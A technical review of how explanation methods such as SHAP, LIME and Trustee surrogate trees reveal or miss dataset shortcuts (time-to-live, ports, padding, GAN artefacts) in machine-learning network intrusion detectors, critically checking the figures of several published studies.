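In *SoK*, a critical survey with its own experiments, Bhusal, Veerabhadran and colleagues (2022) trained a network to find anomalies in the logs of a distributed file system, then used several methods to explain why it flagged one sequence of ten events. Three gradient-based methods gave the most weight to the first event, the receipt of a block of data. Other methods counted that event as evidence against an anomaly. Integrated gradients, LIME and occlusion, which replaces one feature at a time and records the change in the score, gave the most weight to a process terminating. An analyst would investigate different events depending on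 the method.

They also tested explanations of a PDF malware detector and of attempts to detect manipulated images. Across the tests, the average correlation between a feature's attribution and the fall in the score after changing that feature was 0.78 for integrated gradients, 0.68 for occlusion, 0.22 for LIME and 0.17 for SHAP. Gradient-based methods were better overall, as in the malware results, although plain gradients scored only 0.11 on this measure.

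Bhusal and colleagues nevertheless rated occlusion worst overall. For malicious PDFs, it listed creation dates and page counts instead of JavaScript, which they regard as a known sign of malware. They conclude that quantitative scores can mislead. Occlusion has a built-in advantage on a measure that also changes features and records the effect. But it may also have scored well because the network really did rely on creation dates. Warnecke and colleagues found that a time zone in the creation date appeared in 99.9% of malicious PDFs and 85.5% of benign ones, and that integrated gradients ranked it among the top features for their own, similar network. An explanation that looks wrong to an expert may accurately describe a detector that has learned an artefact.

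In the survey's interviews, a malware specialist said they would use only the methods that ranked the position of images first and discard the others. Choosing explanations that way would hide any shortcut the specialist did not expect. A specialist in log analysis thought the block-receipt event should not have ranked first and wanted to know how confident each method was. All four experts said that current methods do not explain decisions well enough for real work, but four people are too few to represent analysts in general.

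In *Evaluating The Explainability of State-of-the-Art Deep Learning-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, Kumar and Thing (2024) compared SHAP with a surrogate tree, a decision tree trained to imitate the detector. For the records that followed a given path through the tree, they calculated the share of features tested along that path that SHAP also ranked highly. They did this for three paths per detector, using traffic from the Mirai botnet.

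The average agreement between SHAP and the tree was 0.38 for a detector called HorusEye and 0 for another called ENIDrift. The reported average for Kitsune is 0.167, but its three reported scores (0.4, 0.6 and 0.1) average 0.37, so agreement was about equal for Kitsune and HorusEye. Even the 0.38 is weak evidence, because the tree for HorusEye predicted the detector's output worse than a constant would have, so SHAP may have agreed with a tree that had learned very little about the detector.

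The same study shows how hard it can be to run these tests on working detectors. LIME needed class probabilities that none of the four detectors supplied, and the available LEMNA code did not support their designs. SHAP took about ten minutes for 1,000 records on Kitsune. On the fourth detector, HELAD, SHAP needed 335 GiB of memory. Kumar and Thing then tried a tenth of the data, but gave up because the training took too long. Standard software for scoring explanations supported none of the detectors. An operator who promises an explanation for every alert should check that the method runs on the detector they intend to buy.

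### Removing a feature can create an impossible record

Descriptive accuracy assumes that setting a feature to zero removes it. That is reasonable for Drebin+, where a zero means that an app lacks a permission. For DAMD, Warnecke and colleagues replaced instructions with a no-op, an instruction that does nothing and that a real program may contain. Flow records have no such neutral value, because zero packets, or a gap of zero seconds between packets, is a measurement.

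The password-guessing flow has 30 packets, 4,600 bytes, a duration of 2 seconds, a mean gap of 0.069 seconds and a mean packet length of 153 bytes. Suppose a detector adds 0.6 to the score if the mean gap is under 0.1 seconds, and 0.4 if the mean packet length disagrees with bytes divided by packets. It learned the second rule from an artefact in synthetic attacks. The flow scores 0.6, and a correct explanation would attribute all of it to the short mean gap.

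| Change to the record | Could such a flow exist? | Score |
|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | 0.6 |
| Set the mean gap to 0 | No | 0.6 |
| Set the mean gap to 1.2 seconds | No, because 30 packets would take 34.8 seconds | 0 |
| Set the mean gap to 1.2 seconds, the duration to 34.8 seconds and the bytes per second to 132 | Yes | 0 |
| Set the mean packet length to 0 | No | 1.0 |

Setting the gap to zero leaves the score unchanged because zero is also a short gap, so the test would wrongly count this against the correct explanation. Setting the packet length to zero raises the score because the altered record looks like a faulty synthetic attack. A GAN-augmented detector could therefore distort the test in a way that a detector trained only on valid records might not. Changing the three timing features together avoids both problems but requires knowing how the features are related.

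Wei and colleagues had a similar difficulty with benign records. When they set the top features of these records to zero, the four detectors classified only 3–8% of them as anomalous. When they instead copied the values from the nearest anomalous record, the figure rose to 22–28%. They treat the higher rate as a sign of a better test. It does make differences between methods easier to see, but copying values from an attack into a benign record can also produce an impossible flow, and the detector may react to that.

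Awasthi, Vediya and colleagues (2026) argue in *HiFi-XAI* that SHAP and LIME explain intrusion detectors poorly because both methods query the detectors with unrealistic records. Their own method computes a form of conditional Shapley value. For each record, it finds similar training records, fits a mixture of five Gaussians to them, and draws values for the left-out features from that mixture.

The paper's formula draws the missing values to match the features that stay fixed, but its published algorithm draws complete records from the mixture and then overwrites the fixed features. If similar flows have between 8 and 12 packets, the method could combine 12 packets with 1,000 bytes and a mean length of 100 bytes, although 1,000 bytes across 12 packets gives a mean of about 83. Staying near the original record probably makes these errors smaller but doesn't prevent them.

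To test the method, Awasthi and colleagues removed the 30 features with the highest average importance and measured how much recall on attacks fell. CICIoT2023 is a dataset of 33 kinds of attack on smart-home devices. These are the comparisons in which both methods explained the same type of model:

| Dataset and model | Recall lost with HiFi-XAI's ranking | Recall lost with SHAP's ranking |
|---|---|---|
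| CICIDS2017, random forest | 7.4 points | 0.02 points |
| CICIoT2023, random forest | 62.9 points | 1.0 point |
| CICIoT2023, XGBoost | 58.6 points | 1.6 points |

The differences are very large, and those for CICIoT2023 are hard to believe. That dataset has only 46 features, so any two lists of 30 share at least 14. If removing SHAP's top 30 features lowered the random forest's recall by just one point, then the 16 features SHAP ranked lowest were enough to detect almost every attack. SHAP may have failed that badly, but Awasthi and colleagues rebuilt the competing systems themselves, and they do not state what they replaced the removed features with or whether they retrained the models. Either choice could change the result.

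Their claim that the method consistently wins by a significant margin does not hold for every row of their results. On CICIDS2017, removing the method's top features lowered a transformer's recall by 1.65 points, while removing LIME's top features lowered a simpler neural network's recall by 1.70. Because the models differ, this comparison doesn't show which method is better. They do report steeper falls for their method on all five models they tested. All these figures evaluate a feature ranking averaged over many records, but an analyst needs an explanation of a single alert.

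HiFi-XAI is also slow on a Raspberry Pi, a small, cheap computer, where one explanation took 125 seconds for a CICIDS2017 record and 71 seconds for a CICIoT2023 record. It then passes the top features to a language model, which writes a short account of the attack. These accounts scored 0.99 out of 1 for similarity in wording to 100 reference texts that the researchers had written, but this score doesn't test whether the attributions are right. If they are wrong, the account will be wrong too, and it may be more convincing than a list of numbers.

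Researchers have not yet agreed on how to remove flow features, so a descriptive-accuracy figure means little without the values used to replace them. Testers could also remove the same number of features at random. If the score falls just as fast, either the explanation has picked features that matter no more than random ones, or the detector is reacting to records that the removal made invalid.

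### Explanations that someone has tampered with

Warnecke and colleagues concluded from published attacks, rather than attacks of their own, that none of the six methods is robust. They add that most attacks need access to the model or control over its answers, and that attacks are harder when features cannot change by small amounts. Bhusal and colleagues also warn that explanations can help an outsider reconstruct parts of the training data, so an operator should be careful about who receives them.

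Wei and colleagues describe xNIDS as relatively robust, but its robustness remains untested because they did not measure whether its explanations stayed correct. They tried 600 modified attack samples, of which 33–53% succeeded depending on the type, but they counted an attack as successful when it got past the detector.

A dishonest supplier is the more worrying case for an audit. Published attacks on LIME and SHAP let whoever controls a model make its biased decisions appear to have harmless reasons. Auditors have no reliable defence against this if they can only send records to the supplier's server and read the scores. With the detector's files, they can run it independently and choose an explanation method that uses the weights.

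## Reading the whole detector through a decision tree

A surrogate tree can give an operator a global explanation of a detector only if it imitates the detector closely. The tree that Kumar and Thing built for HorusEye did not closely imitate its detector. *AI/ML for Network Security* (Jacobs, Beltiukov and colleagues, 2022) presents Trustee, which is designed to produce trees that imitate closely and are still small enough to read.

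### How Trustee builds a tree

Trustee needs a set of records, normally the training set, and a way to send records to the detector and read its outputs. Jacobs and colleagues suggest the starting values below.

1. Run the detector on every record and replace the original labels with its answers. If the detector called a port scan benign, the tree should do the same.
2. Draw a random sample of 30% of the records and split it into a training part and a test part.
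3. Train a decision tree on the training part with CART, a standard method that repeatedly picks the single test that best separates the classes.
4. Find the records in the test part on which the tree and the detector disagree. Add them to the pool again, with the detector's answers, so that later samples contain them more often.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until there are 50 trees, and keep the one with the highest fidelity.
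6. Prune that tree to the k branches that classify the most records, with k = 10.
7. Repeat steps 2 to 6 until there are ten pruned trees, and output the one that agrees most with the others.

Fidelity is the tree's F1 score when the detector's predictions are used as the correct labels. Agreement is the share of records to which two trees give the same label. Suppose step 7 compares only three trees. A and B agree on 96% of records, A and C on 92%, and B and C on 82%. Each tree's average agreement with the other two is 94% for A, 89% for B and 87% for C, so Trustee outputs A.

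Jacobs and colleagues tested some of these choices separately. In the most complicated of three cases, adding the disagreements back made the trees about 20% smaller and raised fidelity by 2–3%. It was unnecessary in the other two, where the trees were already small. They also ran Trustee 50 times without step 7. Most of the resulting trees agreed closely, but a few agreed with the rest on only about 80% of records, so a single run can produce an unrepresentative tree. Step 7 reduces that risk, but ten trees built from the same records can still share a mistake.

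### Eight real attacks, copied many times

In a Heartbleed attack, the attacker sends a message whose length field overstates its size, and a vulnerable server fills the rest of its reply with data from its memory. Jacobs and colleagues trained a random forest on the 78 flow features of CICIDS2017 to recognise benign traffic and 13 kinds of attack. They balanced the training data by duplicating records of the smaller classes. Three of the dataset's 11 Heartbleed flows fell into the test set, leaving eight for training, and the forest identified Heartbleed with an F1 of 1.

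The unpruned surrogate tree had 899 nodes, too many for anyone to follow. With k = 3, its main rules were:

- If the largest packet from the server exceeds about 12,000 bytes, the flow is Heartbleed.
- Otherwise, if the destination port is 21 or lower, it is password guessing over FTP, a file-transfer protocol.
- Otherwise, if the port is 22, it is password guessing over SSH.

The port rules are an obvious weakness, because they would also label an ordinary file transfer as an attack. The flaw in the Heartbleed rule is harder to see, because leaked memory does make replies large. When Jacobs and colleagues removed the feature that rule used, the total time between the server's packets also separated Heartbleed almost perfectly. The packet captures showed that the attacker had never closed the connection between heartbeat messages, which pushed both values up.

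They then generated 1,000 new Heartbleed attacks with the same tool, but closed the connection once the server had leaked its data. The forest detected none of them, and its F1 fell from 1 to 0. The perfect score had been measured on three test flows from the same recording as the training flows.

The new attacks also exposed a fault in the pruned tree. Their largest packets were about as big as before. If those packets stayed above the 12,000-byte threshold, the tree would have labelled every attack Heartbleed, but the forest labelled none that way. So although the tree had a fidelity of 0.99 on the dataset, it seems to have mispredicted the forest's label for all 1,000 new attacks. The tree helped the researchers find the weakness only because they went on to remove its top feature and inspect the packets.

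This forest was trained on duplicated records, not GAN output, so the case is only an analogy for detectors trained with GAN-generated data. A generator trained on the same eight flows would probably reproduce the long-open connection too, but Jacobs and colleagues did not test this.

### How pruning can remove the rare classes

Heartbleed appears in the three-branch tree only because of the duplication. The 14 classes are equal in size, so each makes up about 7% of the records, and the Heartbleed branch holds 7%. In the original training data of about 2.1 million flows, the same branch would hold eight flows, or 0.0004%, and any branch with more would rank above it.

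Jacobs and colleagues justify the pruning by arguing that the smallest branches often reflect overfitting, so an auditor can ignore them when looking for the main decisions. This assumption is poor for rare attacks, whose branches are small because few records exist. Sampling makes the problem worse because it can miss a rare attack entirely. If an attack has eight flows and each has a 30% chance of selection, about 6% of samples will contain none of them. Jacobs and colleagues acknowledge that uniform sampling assumes balanced classes and recommend balancing the data first.

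An audit should report the tree's fidelity for each class, because a tree can lack the branch for a rare attack and still have high overall fidelity, just as a detector can miss rare attacks and still have high accuracy.

Balancing brings the rare class back into view, but it also lets the generator influence which rules the auditor sees. Take the earlier training set of 1,000 benign flows, 20 real attacks and 980 synthetic ones, of which 588 have the packet-length mismatch. Suppose that one column flags this mismatch, and that the detector has learned both the mismatch and a true sign of attack:

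| Branch | All training records | Real records only |
|---|---|---|
| No mismatch, no true sign: benign | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Mismatch: attack | 588 | 0 |
| No mismatch, true sign: attack | 412 | 20 |

If the auditor keeps only the top two branches on the full training set, the tree shows the artefact but loses the rule that catches every real attack. On real records alone, the tree keeps that rule but no longer shows the artefact. Since neither tree shows both, it would be better to rank the branches separately within each class and list how many real and synthetic records each branch holds.

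The ranking also favours classes that a single test can separate. A balanced class with 7% of the records stays high in the ranking if one branch covers all of it, but if recognising it takes 20 branches, each covers only about 0.35% of the records. This helps find artefacts, which often separate a class in one step, but it can hide the more complicated rules needed to recognise real attacks.

### Time-to-live and other artefacts in CICIDS2017

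Port numbers are a shortcut in many datasets besides this one. In *Establishing the Contaminating Effect of Metadata Feature Inclusion*, D'hooge, Verkerken and colleagues (2022) trained small random forests on the destination port alone. On ten datasets, including CICIDS2017, the forests separated attacks from benign traffic with 70–100% accuracy on balanced test sets. The researchers accept that a port can carry some real information, because certain attacks target certain services. But benign traffic in testbeds goes to only a few services, and nothing offsets the resulting pattern, so they recommend leaving ports out altogether.

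Removing the obvious fields is not always enough. Jacobs and colleagues examined nPrintML, a detector that reads individual bits from packet headers. It takes 896 features from each of a flow's first five packets, 4,480 in all, and reached an F1 of 0.999 on CICIDS2017. The main branches of its surrogate tree tested bits of the time-to-live field, which also revealed the attacks in the 1998 recordings behind NSL-KDD.

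The cause was again the layout of the testbed. The attackers' machines were outside the monitored network and the benign users' were inside. Most attacks came from a machine running Kali Linux, which sends packets with a time-to-live of 64, and the distributed denial-of-service attack came from Windows 8.1, which starts at 128. If the attack packets crossed two routers, they would arrive with 62 or 126. The bit worth 32 is 1 in 62 and 126 but 0 in 64 and 128, so it could separate outside machines from inside ones. The bit worth 64 would then separate the Windows machine from the Kali one.

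Jacobs and colleagues blanked out the time-to-live bits and other prominent features, retrained the model, and repeated this until only the TCP options remained. The F1 was still 0.990. With thousands of features and so little variety in the traffic, the model could always use another bit that happened to match the labels.

They also tested the original model on traffic from their university's network, using alerts from Suricata as labels:

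| Class | Flows | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Benign | 1,337 | 0.72 |
| Denial of service | 1,344 | 0.00 |
| Port scan | 1,366 | 0.13 |

Suricata makes mistakes too, so some of these labels may be wrong, but those errors are unlikely to explain such a collapse. The tree shows part of the reason. To detect port scans, the model checked whether a flow lacked a second packet, which was true of most scans in its training data. On the university network, most scanners sent a second packet to reset the connection.

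Similarly, three branches of the tree for Kitsune reproduced most of its anomaly scores on the Mirai recording (an R² of 0.94, where 1 is perfect), and they tested little more than the number of packets in a recent time window. When Jacobs and colleagues spread the infected devices' requests out over time, the attack's anomaly scores fell into the range for benign traffic. They stress that this result on the Mirai recording does not show that Kitsune fails on other attacks.

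### A perfect imitation that missed most of the shortcuts

The clearest limit of a surrogate tree appears in a related task, distinguishing traffic sent through a virtual private network (VPN) from other traffic. Jacobs and colleagues studied a neural network that does this using the first 784 bytes of each session. Their surrogate tree used only three of those bytes and matched all of the network's decisions on the test data.

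The bytes reflected a difference in recording format, not VPN use. The non-VPN recordings included Ethernet headers, which about 90% of the VPN recordings lacked, so the same byte position held different fields in the two classes. Byte 49 was usually the protocol number, either 6 or 17, in VPN traffic and part of a hardware address in non-VPN traffic.

If the network had relied on these three bytes alone, changing them in the VPN sessions to resemble non-VPN traffic would have made it misclassify those sessions. It did not:

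| Bytes changed | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.955 |
| 43, 47 and 49 | 0.955 |
| 32 to 63 | 0.856 |
| 0 to 63 | 0.734 |
| 0 to 127 | 0.398 |

Many other bytes also differed between the two kinds of recording, and the network could use those instead. On unaltered data, these differences occur together, so a tree needs only a few of them to predict the network's output. Perfect fidelity on the test set showed that the tree's output matched the network's there, but the two may have relied on different bytes.

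A GAN-augmented detector could have the same problem if its generator leaves several artefacts, such as fractional packet counts and inconsistent packet lengths. The tree might show only one of them, and an operator who corrected it might wrongly conclude that the detector was sound.

Jacobs and colleagues therefore treat a confirmed shortcut as proof that a detector is not credible, but they do not treat the failure to find one as proof that it is. Confirming a shortcut also takes judgement, because a tree with very few features may mean either that the detector relies on a shortcut or that the task is easy and never needed a neural network. With Trustee, someone who knows how the traffic should behave has to decide which explanation is right.

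The January 2025 editorial *When Something Looks Too Good To Be True, It Usually Is!*, by Willinger, Ferreira and colleagues, summarises the use of Trustee on nine models from eight reproducible papers. The group judged none of the models credible and traced every failure to the training data. The editorial was not peer reviewed, and the group includes Trustee's creators. They chose the papers through an informal survey, so the result doesn't show how common such failures are. They also concede that a decision tree cannot adequately imitate some models.

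### Equal scores, different rules

Jacobs and colleagues describe all these failures as underspecification. They took the term from *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020), where it has a narrower meaning. There, a training procedure is underspecified if it can produce many models that score about equally well on held-out data but behave differently elsewhere. Which model it produces may depend on something as arbitrary as the random seed.

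D'Amour and colleagues contrast this with cases where a model needs the shortcut to get the best score. They describe a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks doctors draw around suspicious lesions. Those marks carry information that the rest of the image may lack, so any model with the best possible score on that data would use them. When the problem is underspecified, a model that uses a sound rule could score just as well, but nothing in the training procedure favours it.

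"Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning" reports underspecification in image recognition, medical imaging, language processing and health-record analysis, but does not cover intrusion detectors. A surrogate tree describes only one trained detector. If intrusion detectors are underspecified too, retraining with a new seed could replace a harmless rule with a shortcut. GAN augmentation adds more variation because the generator also depends on a seed. An operator who retrains regularly would have to repeat the audit each time.

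As a remedy, D'Amour and colleagues propose stress tests, which check specific behaviours that ordinary test data do not cover. One kind compares results across groups, such as recall on password guessing for each attack tool. Another uses data that differ from the training data in a known way, as the new Heartbleed attacks did. A third alters individual inputs and checks whether the detector's answer changes, as in the VPN experiment. A surrogate tree is useful for designing such tests because it suggests which features to change.

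### Collecting the data again

*In Search of netUnicorn* (Beltiukov, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) describes how to remove a shortcut found in an audit by recording new traffic. The team's platform, netUnicorn, lets researchers describe a data-collection experiment as a series of small tasks and run it on different networks. The team trained four models to detect password guessing against a website, using traffic from a university network, and tested them on traffic from several cloud providers. After each round, they read the Trustee tree, looked for the cause of any suspicious rule, and changed the data-collection experiment.

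| Collection | Test at the top of the tree | F1, university | F1, cloud | F1, cloud, with SMOTE-type balancing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Time-to-live of 63 or less | 1.00 | 0.56–0.66 | 0.41–0.71 |
| 2 | TCP window of the server's first packet | 0.97–1.00 | 0.61–0.78 | 0.66–0.75 |
| 3 | Average size of the client's segments | 0.88–0.97 | 0.92–0.95 | 0.93–0.96 |

In the first collection, almost all the machines that produced benign traffic had the same time-to-live, so the models treated traffic with other values as attacks. Mixing the machines removed this shortcut but revealed another, the TCP window, which limits how much data the other side may send at once. For the last collection, Beltiukov and colleagues made the attack tool open a new connection for each guess and added a larger and more varied set of benign traffic. Scores then fell on the university's own traffic and rose on the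 cloud traffic, as one would expect if the earlier models had relied on local artefacts.

The last column, which shows balancing with the SMOTE variant SYMPROD, is the closest of these results to GAN augmentation. On both of the first two collections, SYMPROD raised the cloud score of three models by 0.05–0.10 and lowered that of the fourth. Its effect was far smaller than that of better data. Interpolating between attacks that share a time-to-live produces more attacks with the same time-to-live.

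The last collection changed several things at once, so we can't tell which corrections produced the gain. Beltiukov and colleagues also don't claim that the final models are free of shortcuts. When they switched the attack tool from Patator to Hydra, both of which guess passwords, the average F1 dropped to about 0.84. It rose to 0.93 after they retrained the models on both.

### Searching for shortcuts automatically

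Reading trees and collecting traffic take expert time. In *ShortcutCatcher*, Zhao, Boffa and colleagues (2026) try to automate part of this work, using a small labelled verification set from a different time or network than the training set. The program trains a model and finds its five most important features. It then retrains the model without each of the five in turn, and permanently removes the one whose absence gives the best result on the verification set. It repeats these steps, keeps the best model found, and tests that model on a further set of records.

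They tested it on traffic classification, not intrusion detection. These are results for random forests, with macro F1 in percent, where the later traffic also had altered addresses and timestamps to imitate another network:

| Task | Test set from the training period | Later traffic, before removal | Later traffic, after removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of service inside a VPN | 53.9 | 11.4 | 36.4 |
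| Which of 27 Android apps | 66.5 | 17.3 | 26.5 |
| Which of 120 websites | 61.4 | 9.5 | 20.5 |

The scores roughly double or triple in two of the three tasks but stay low. Zhao and colleagues consider the final scores a realistic measure of how hard the tasks are.

The program also found an artefact that they say nobody had reported. A TCP checksum is calculated from a packet's contents, so it should vary from packet to packet. In the Android data, all packets in a flow shared one checksum because the devices left the calculation to their network hardware. The checksum therefore identified the flow. It also helped reveal the app, because the researchers who made the dataset had recorded one app after another.

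This procedure could in principle expose a generator's artefacts, because a feature that helps only on synthetic records would be important in training and useless on real verification data. But it needs labelled examples of each class from another setting, and an operator who had those for a rare attack would have less need of a GAN. It also removes one feature at a time, so it can miss shortcuts that involve several features. If a flow exporter writes the same feature twice, deleting one copy doesn't help because the other remains. Zhao and colleagues also altered the addresses and timestamps themselves, so the procedure's success on those fields partly reflects what they already suspected.

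### Artefacts added while preparing the data

Recording cleaner traffic does not help if the artefact enters later. Moczkodan and Ragab (2026), in *Do Transformers Actually Help Intrusion Detection?*, grouped the flows of CICIDS2017 into conversations between the same addresses and ports, and gave their models windows of 20 consecutive flows. About 73% of the windows contained fewer than 20 real flows. Earlier studies filled the gap by repeating the last flow, so Moczkodan and Ragab did the same, then tried zeros with an instruction to ignore them. They also tested the models on conversations absent from the training data. The macro F1 scores were:

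| Model | Repeated flows | Ignored zeros | Ignored zeros, new conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.78 | 0.53 | 0.55 |
| LSTM (a recurrent network) | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| Random forest, last flow only | 0.77 | not applicable | 0.78 |

The Transformer's false-alarm rate was 0.04% when short conversations were padded with repeated flows and 2.7% on new conversations padded with zeros. Moczkodan and Ragab conclude that the Transformer had used the repetition as a cue. The number of copies depends on how short a conversation was, so it could help identify an attack tool.

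The drop might also mean that the Transformer is harder to train when windows are padded with zeros. It scored 0.89 on windows that needed no padding, so it can learn from real sequences, although that test covered only nine of the 13 classes. A surrogate tree built on single flows could not show which explanation is right, because the repetition is visible only across the whole window. The tree would need all 20 flows, or 1,520 values, as input.

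The averages also hide a failure on a rare class. From the random split with repeated flows to the new conversations with zeros, the LSTM's macro F1 fell by only 0.02, but its recall on botnet traffic dropped from 0.80 to 0.22.

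## What explanations of GAN-augmented detectors have shown, and how to test them

Several published detectors use GAN-generated training records and SHAP or a similar explanation method, and their developers usually present the explanations as evidence that the detector is sound. To support that claim, they would have to train the same detector without the synthetic records and compare the two sets of explanations. The developers of the four systems examined closely below report no figures for such a comparison.

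### A detector meant for court

The most demanding goal is a detector whose output an expert witness could defend. Vela and Pellicer set it in *Forensic-Oriented Intrusion Detection Using Synthetic Network Traffic Data and Explainable Artificial Intelligence*. Forensic standards require investigators to leave original evidence unaltered, so Vela and Pellicer preserve the captured traffic, generate synthetic records from it with CTGAN, and train the detector on those records. The detector is an XGBoost model with 100 decision trees that separates attacks from benign traffic but doesn't identify the type of attack. Because it uses decision trees, the results may not apply to neural networks.

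Vela and Pellicer trained it on real records, on synthetic records and on a mixture, and tested each version on real traffic. The macro F1 scores were:

| Dataset | Features used | Real | Synthetic | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CICIDS2017 | 78 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.87 |
| UNSW-NB15 | 45 | 0.98 | 0.52 | 0.98 |
| Kitsune | 7 | 0.96 | 0.24 | 0.96 |

The detector that scored 0.96 on CICIDS2017 was trained on synthetic records that were not very realistic. Their mean Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic was 0.38, where 0 would mean identical distributions. The score is weaker support for synthetic training than it looks, because the detector probably needs only a few broad differences between the classes to reach it. Vela and Pellicer also take the 0.38 as confirmation that the synthetic records protect privacy, but it can't confirm this, because a generator could copy one record in ten exactly and still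 produce the same figure.

On Kitsune, the detector trained on synthetic records caught every attack, but its precision of 0.22 and accuracy of 0.26 imply that it also raised alerts on about 94% of the benign records. Vela and Pellicer attribute the failures to too few features and suggest a minimum of about 30 numeric ones. Three datasets that differ in many other ways cannot establish such a threshold. UNSW-NB15 also has 45 features, so it should have met that minimum unless many of them don't count as numeric.

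In explaining these failures, they also refer to a Gaussian copula, a simpler generator that models each column separately and links the columns through a table of correlations. They recommend CTGAN as a possible remedy, although they name CTGAN in the methods section as the generator they used. The two generators would leave different artefacts, so an auditor would need to know which one produced the records.

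The mixture of real and synthetic records is the closest of the three conditions to ordinary augmentation. Vela and Pellicer attribute its low score on CICIDS2017 to its larger share of benign records, which made up about 78% of the mixed training set but 60% of the synthetic one. That may be right, but they did not test it. Roughly four fifths of CICIDS2017 is benign, so a real training set with the dataset's own proportions would be just as imbalanced, and the detector trained on real records scored 0.97. Training on a mixture with 60% benign records would show whether the proportions were responsible.

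The evidence on explanations is much weaker than the evidence on accuracy. The published SHAP ranking, led by flow duration, bytes per second and packets per second, describes the detector trained on real records, so it cannot show what the detectors trained on synthetic and mixed records learned. Vela and Pellicer rate the stability of explanations as "high" for real and synthetic training and "reduced" for the mixture, but report no measure of stability. They also find, for example, that the same three features matter most for real and synthetic port scans. If a single detector produced both sets of attributions, this shows only that it treats the two kinds of record similarly, not that training on synthetic records leads to the same rules.

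Their interpretations of individual features show how easily a plausible story can be fitted to an attribution. In the text, they describe password guessing as many short connections, but in the table of forensic indicators they interpret flow duration in such attacks as a sign of persistent connections. They also interpret destination port as evidence that someone tried many ports in turn, which a single flow record cannot show because it contains only one destination port. The detector is at least as likely to have learned a shortcut of the kind that D'hooge and colleagues found with ports.

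### What the published explanations leave out

The four systems provide few of the details that a reader needs to interpret their attributions:

| System | Source of synthetic records | Detector | Records explained | Background data | Comparison with training on real records only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vela and Pellicer | CTGAN | XGBoost | One attack, and unspecified sets of real and synthetic attacks | Not stated | Detection scores |
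| Patel, Garg and Cherukuri | Clustering | XGBoost, random forest, neural network | Not stated | Not stated | Detection scores and a chart of feature importance |
| Gyawali and colleagues | CTGAN | Neural network | Not stated | Not stated | Detection curves |
| *A Hybrid CTGAN-SMOTE and VAE-LSTM Framework* | SMOTE and CTGAN | LSTM | Not stated | Not stated | None |

Patel, Garg and Cherukuri (2026), in *Generative AI for Encrypted Traffic Analysis*, come closest to the right comparison. They chart the importance of seven flow features for models trained on real and on synthetic records, and describe the two patterns as consistent. But they report no rank correlation or repeated runs, so readers can't judge how close the patterns are or how close they would be by chance.

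Patel and colleagues generate records by grouping similar flows into clusters, picking a cluster, and adding random variation around its centre, rather than by using a GAN. They labelled the flows with Isolation Forest, a method that flags records which are easy to separate from the rest, and set it to call 10% of them anomalous. The feature importances therefore describe how a model reproduces the choices of Isolation Forest, not how it recognises attacks. XGBoost reached 93.1% accuracy after synthetic training, but a model that called every flow normal would be right about 90% of the time.

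Gyawali, Sartipi and colleagues, in *Enhanced and Explainable Deep Learning-Based Intrusion Detection in IoT Networks*, used a GAN called CTGAN to add 10,000 records to each of the two rare classes of NSL-KDD. If they started from the 52 User-to-Root (U2R) records in the standard training set, only about 0.5% of the resulting U2R records would be real. They then selected features, trained a neural network with one hidden layer of 50 units, and explained it with Deep SHAP.

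For U2R attacks, the network relied most on the number of open command shells and on whether a shell had administrator rights. Both features make sense because a U2R attack gives a user those rights. But if Gyawali and colleagues averaged the attributions over the expanded data, more than 99% of the U2R records in that average came from the generator. The area under the detection curve for this class, where 1 is perfect, rose from 0.73 to 0.99. This gain cannot be credited to CTGAN alone, because they selected features and added records at the same time. They also do not say whether the test set remained entirely real.

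In Gyawali and colleagues' SHAP chart for UNSW-NB15, "id" is the sixth most important of 19 features. Hugging Face's *UNSW-NB15*, a copy of the dataset's files, lists this column before the traffic measurements, with a whole number in every row, so it looks like a row number. If the file groups records by class, a detector can infer the label from the row number, which live traffic does not have. The two time-to-live features that rank first and third are also suspect, because the same field exposed the testbed's layout in CICIDS2017. SHAP made these features visible, but Gyawali and colleagues explain the time-to-live features as useful for analysing connections and do not discuss "id".

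An automatic check of column names would not have caught it, because the name "id" would pass. *Multi-Level Distributional Entropy from Flow Summary Statistics for Explainable Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) describes such a check, a sensible precaution before computing SHAP values, which confirms that no feature name contains "label", "class", "attack" or similar words.

*A Hybrid CTGAN-SMOTE and VAE-LSTM Framework for Interpretable Intrusion Detection* (2026) makes the strongest claim, that its model "relies on legitimate network indicators rather than synthetic noise or dataset artifacts". It bases this on SHAP, applied to an LSTM trained on the 2018 successor to CICIDS2017. SHAP cannot prove the claim, because it identifies the features a model uses but not whether the patterns in them came from an attack, a testbed or a generator. Mean packet length and time-to-live, for example,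 are legitimate network measurements, but a detector can use either as a shortcut.

The evidence is also inconsistent, because the abstract lists source and destination ports among the key features while the analysis describes ports as secondary. A high rank for the source port would be odd, since the client's operating system normally picks a new one for each connection.

The training set included 59 SQL-injection attacks, which insert database commands into a web form, and CTGAN added 3,000 more. Real attacks therefore made up at most 2% of that class, even before counting the records from SMOTE. The reported F1 score of 0.954 pools all attacks, so it doesn't show how well the detector handles SQL injection. The system's accuracy was 99.1% on one test split but averaged 90.3% in ten-fold cross-validation. About 89.8% of that test split was benign, so if the folds had similar proportions,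 a detector that never raised an alert would have done almost as well in cross-validation.

Two related systems address different questions. Saykat, Haque and colleagues (2026), in *An efficient and interpretable intrusion detection framework for software-defined networks*, balance their data with a GAN, then use SHAP, LIME and two other methods to explain an XGBoost model rather than a deep network. *Synthetic Data-Driven Explainability for Federated Learning-Based Intrusion Detection System* (2026) uses GAN records as reference inputs for SHAP and LIME, because its neural network learns from several organisations that do not share their traffic. It reports that the resulting explanations are close to those based on real data. This is encouraging for privacy, but an auditor who relies on synthetic reference records also needs some real ones, because a pattern that appears throughout the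 generator's output may otherwise look normal.

### How much rankings change with the seed alone

Tyrovolas and colleagues argue that because they had prevented leakage, differences between importance rankings reflect oversampling and not contamination from the test data. For neural networks, the differences could also come from the random seed, because retraining on identical data with a new seed can change a network's explanations.

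*A Critical Assessment of Interpretable and Explainable Machine Learning for Intrusion Detection* (2024) trained a small neural network on two network traffic datasets and ranked the features with SHAP and with permutation importance, which shuffles one feature at a time and measures the loss of accuracy. On traffic from a 5G testbed, the top feature was the same for both random seeds shown. On a dataset of denial-of-service attacks in which only 0.6% of flows were benign, the top features differed substantially between seeds and between methods.

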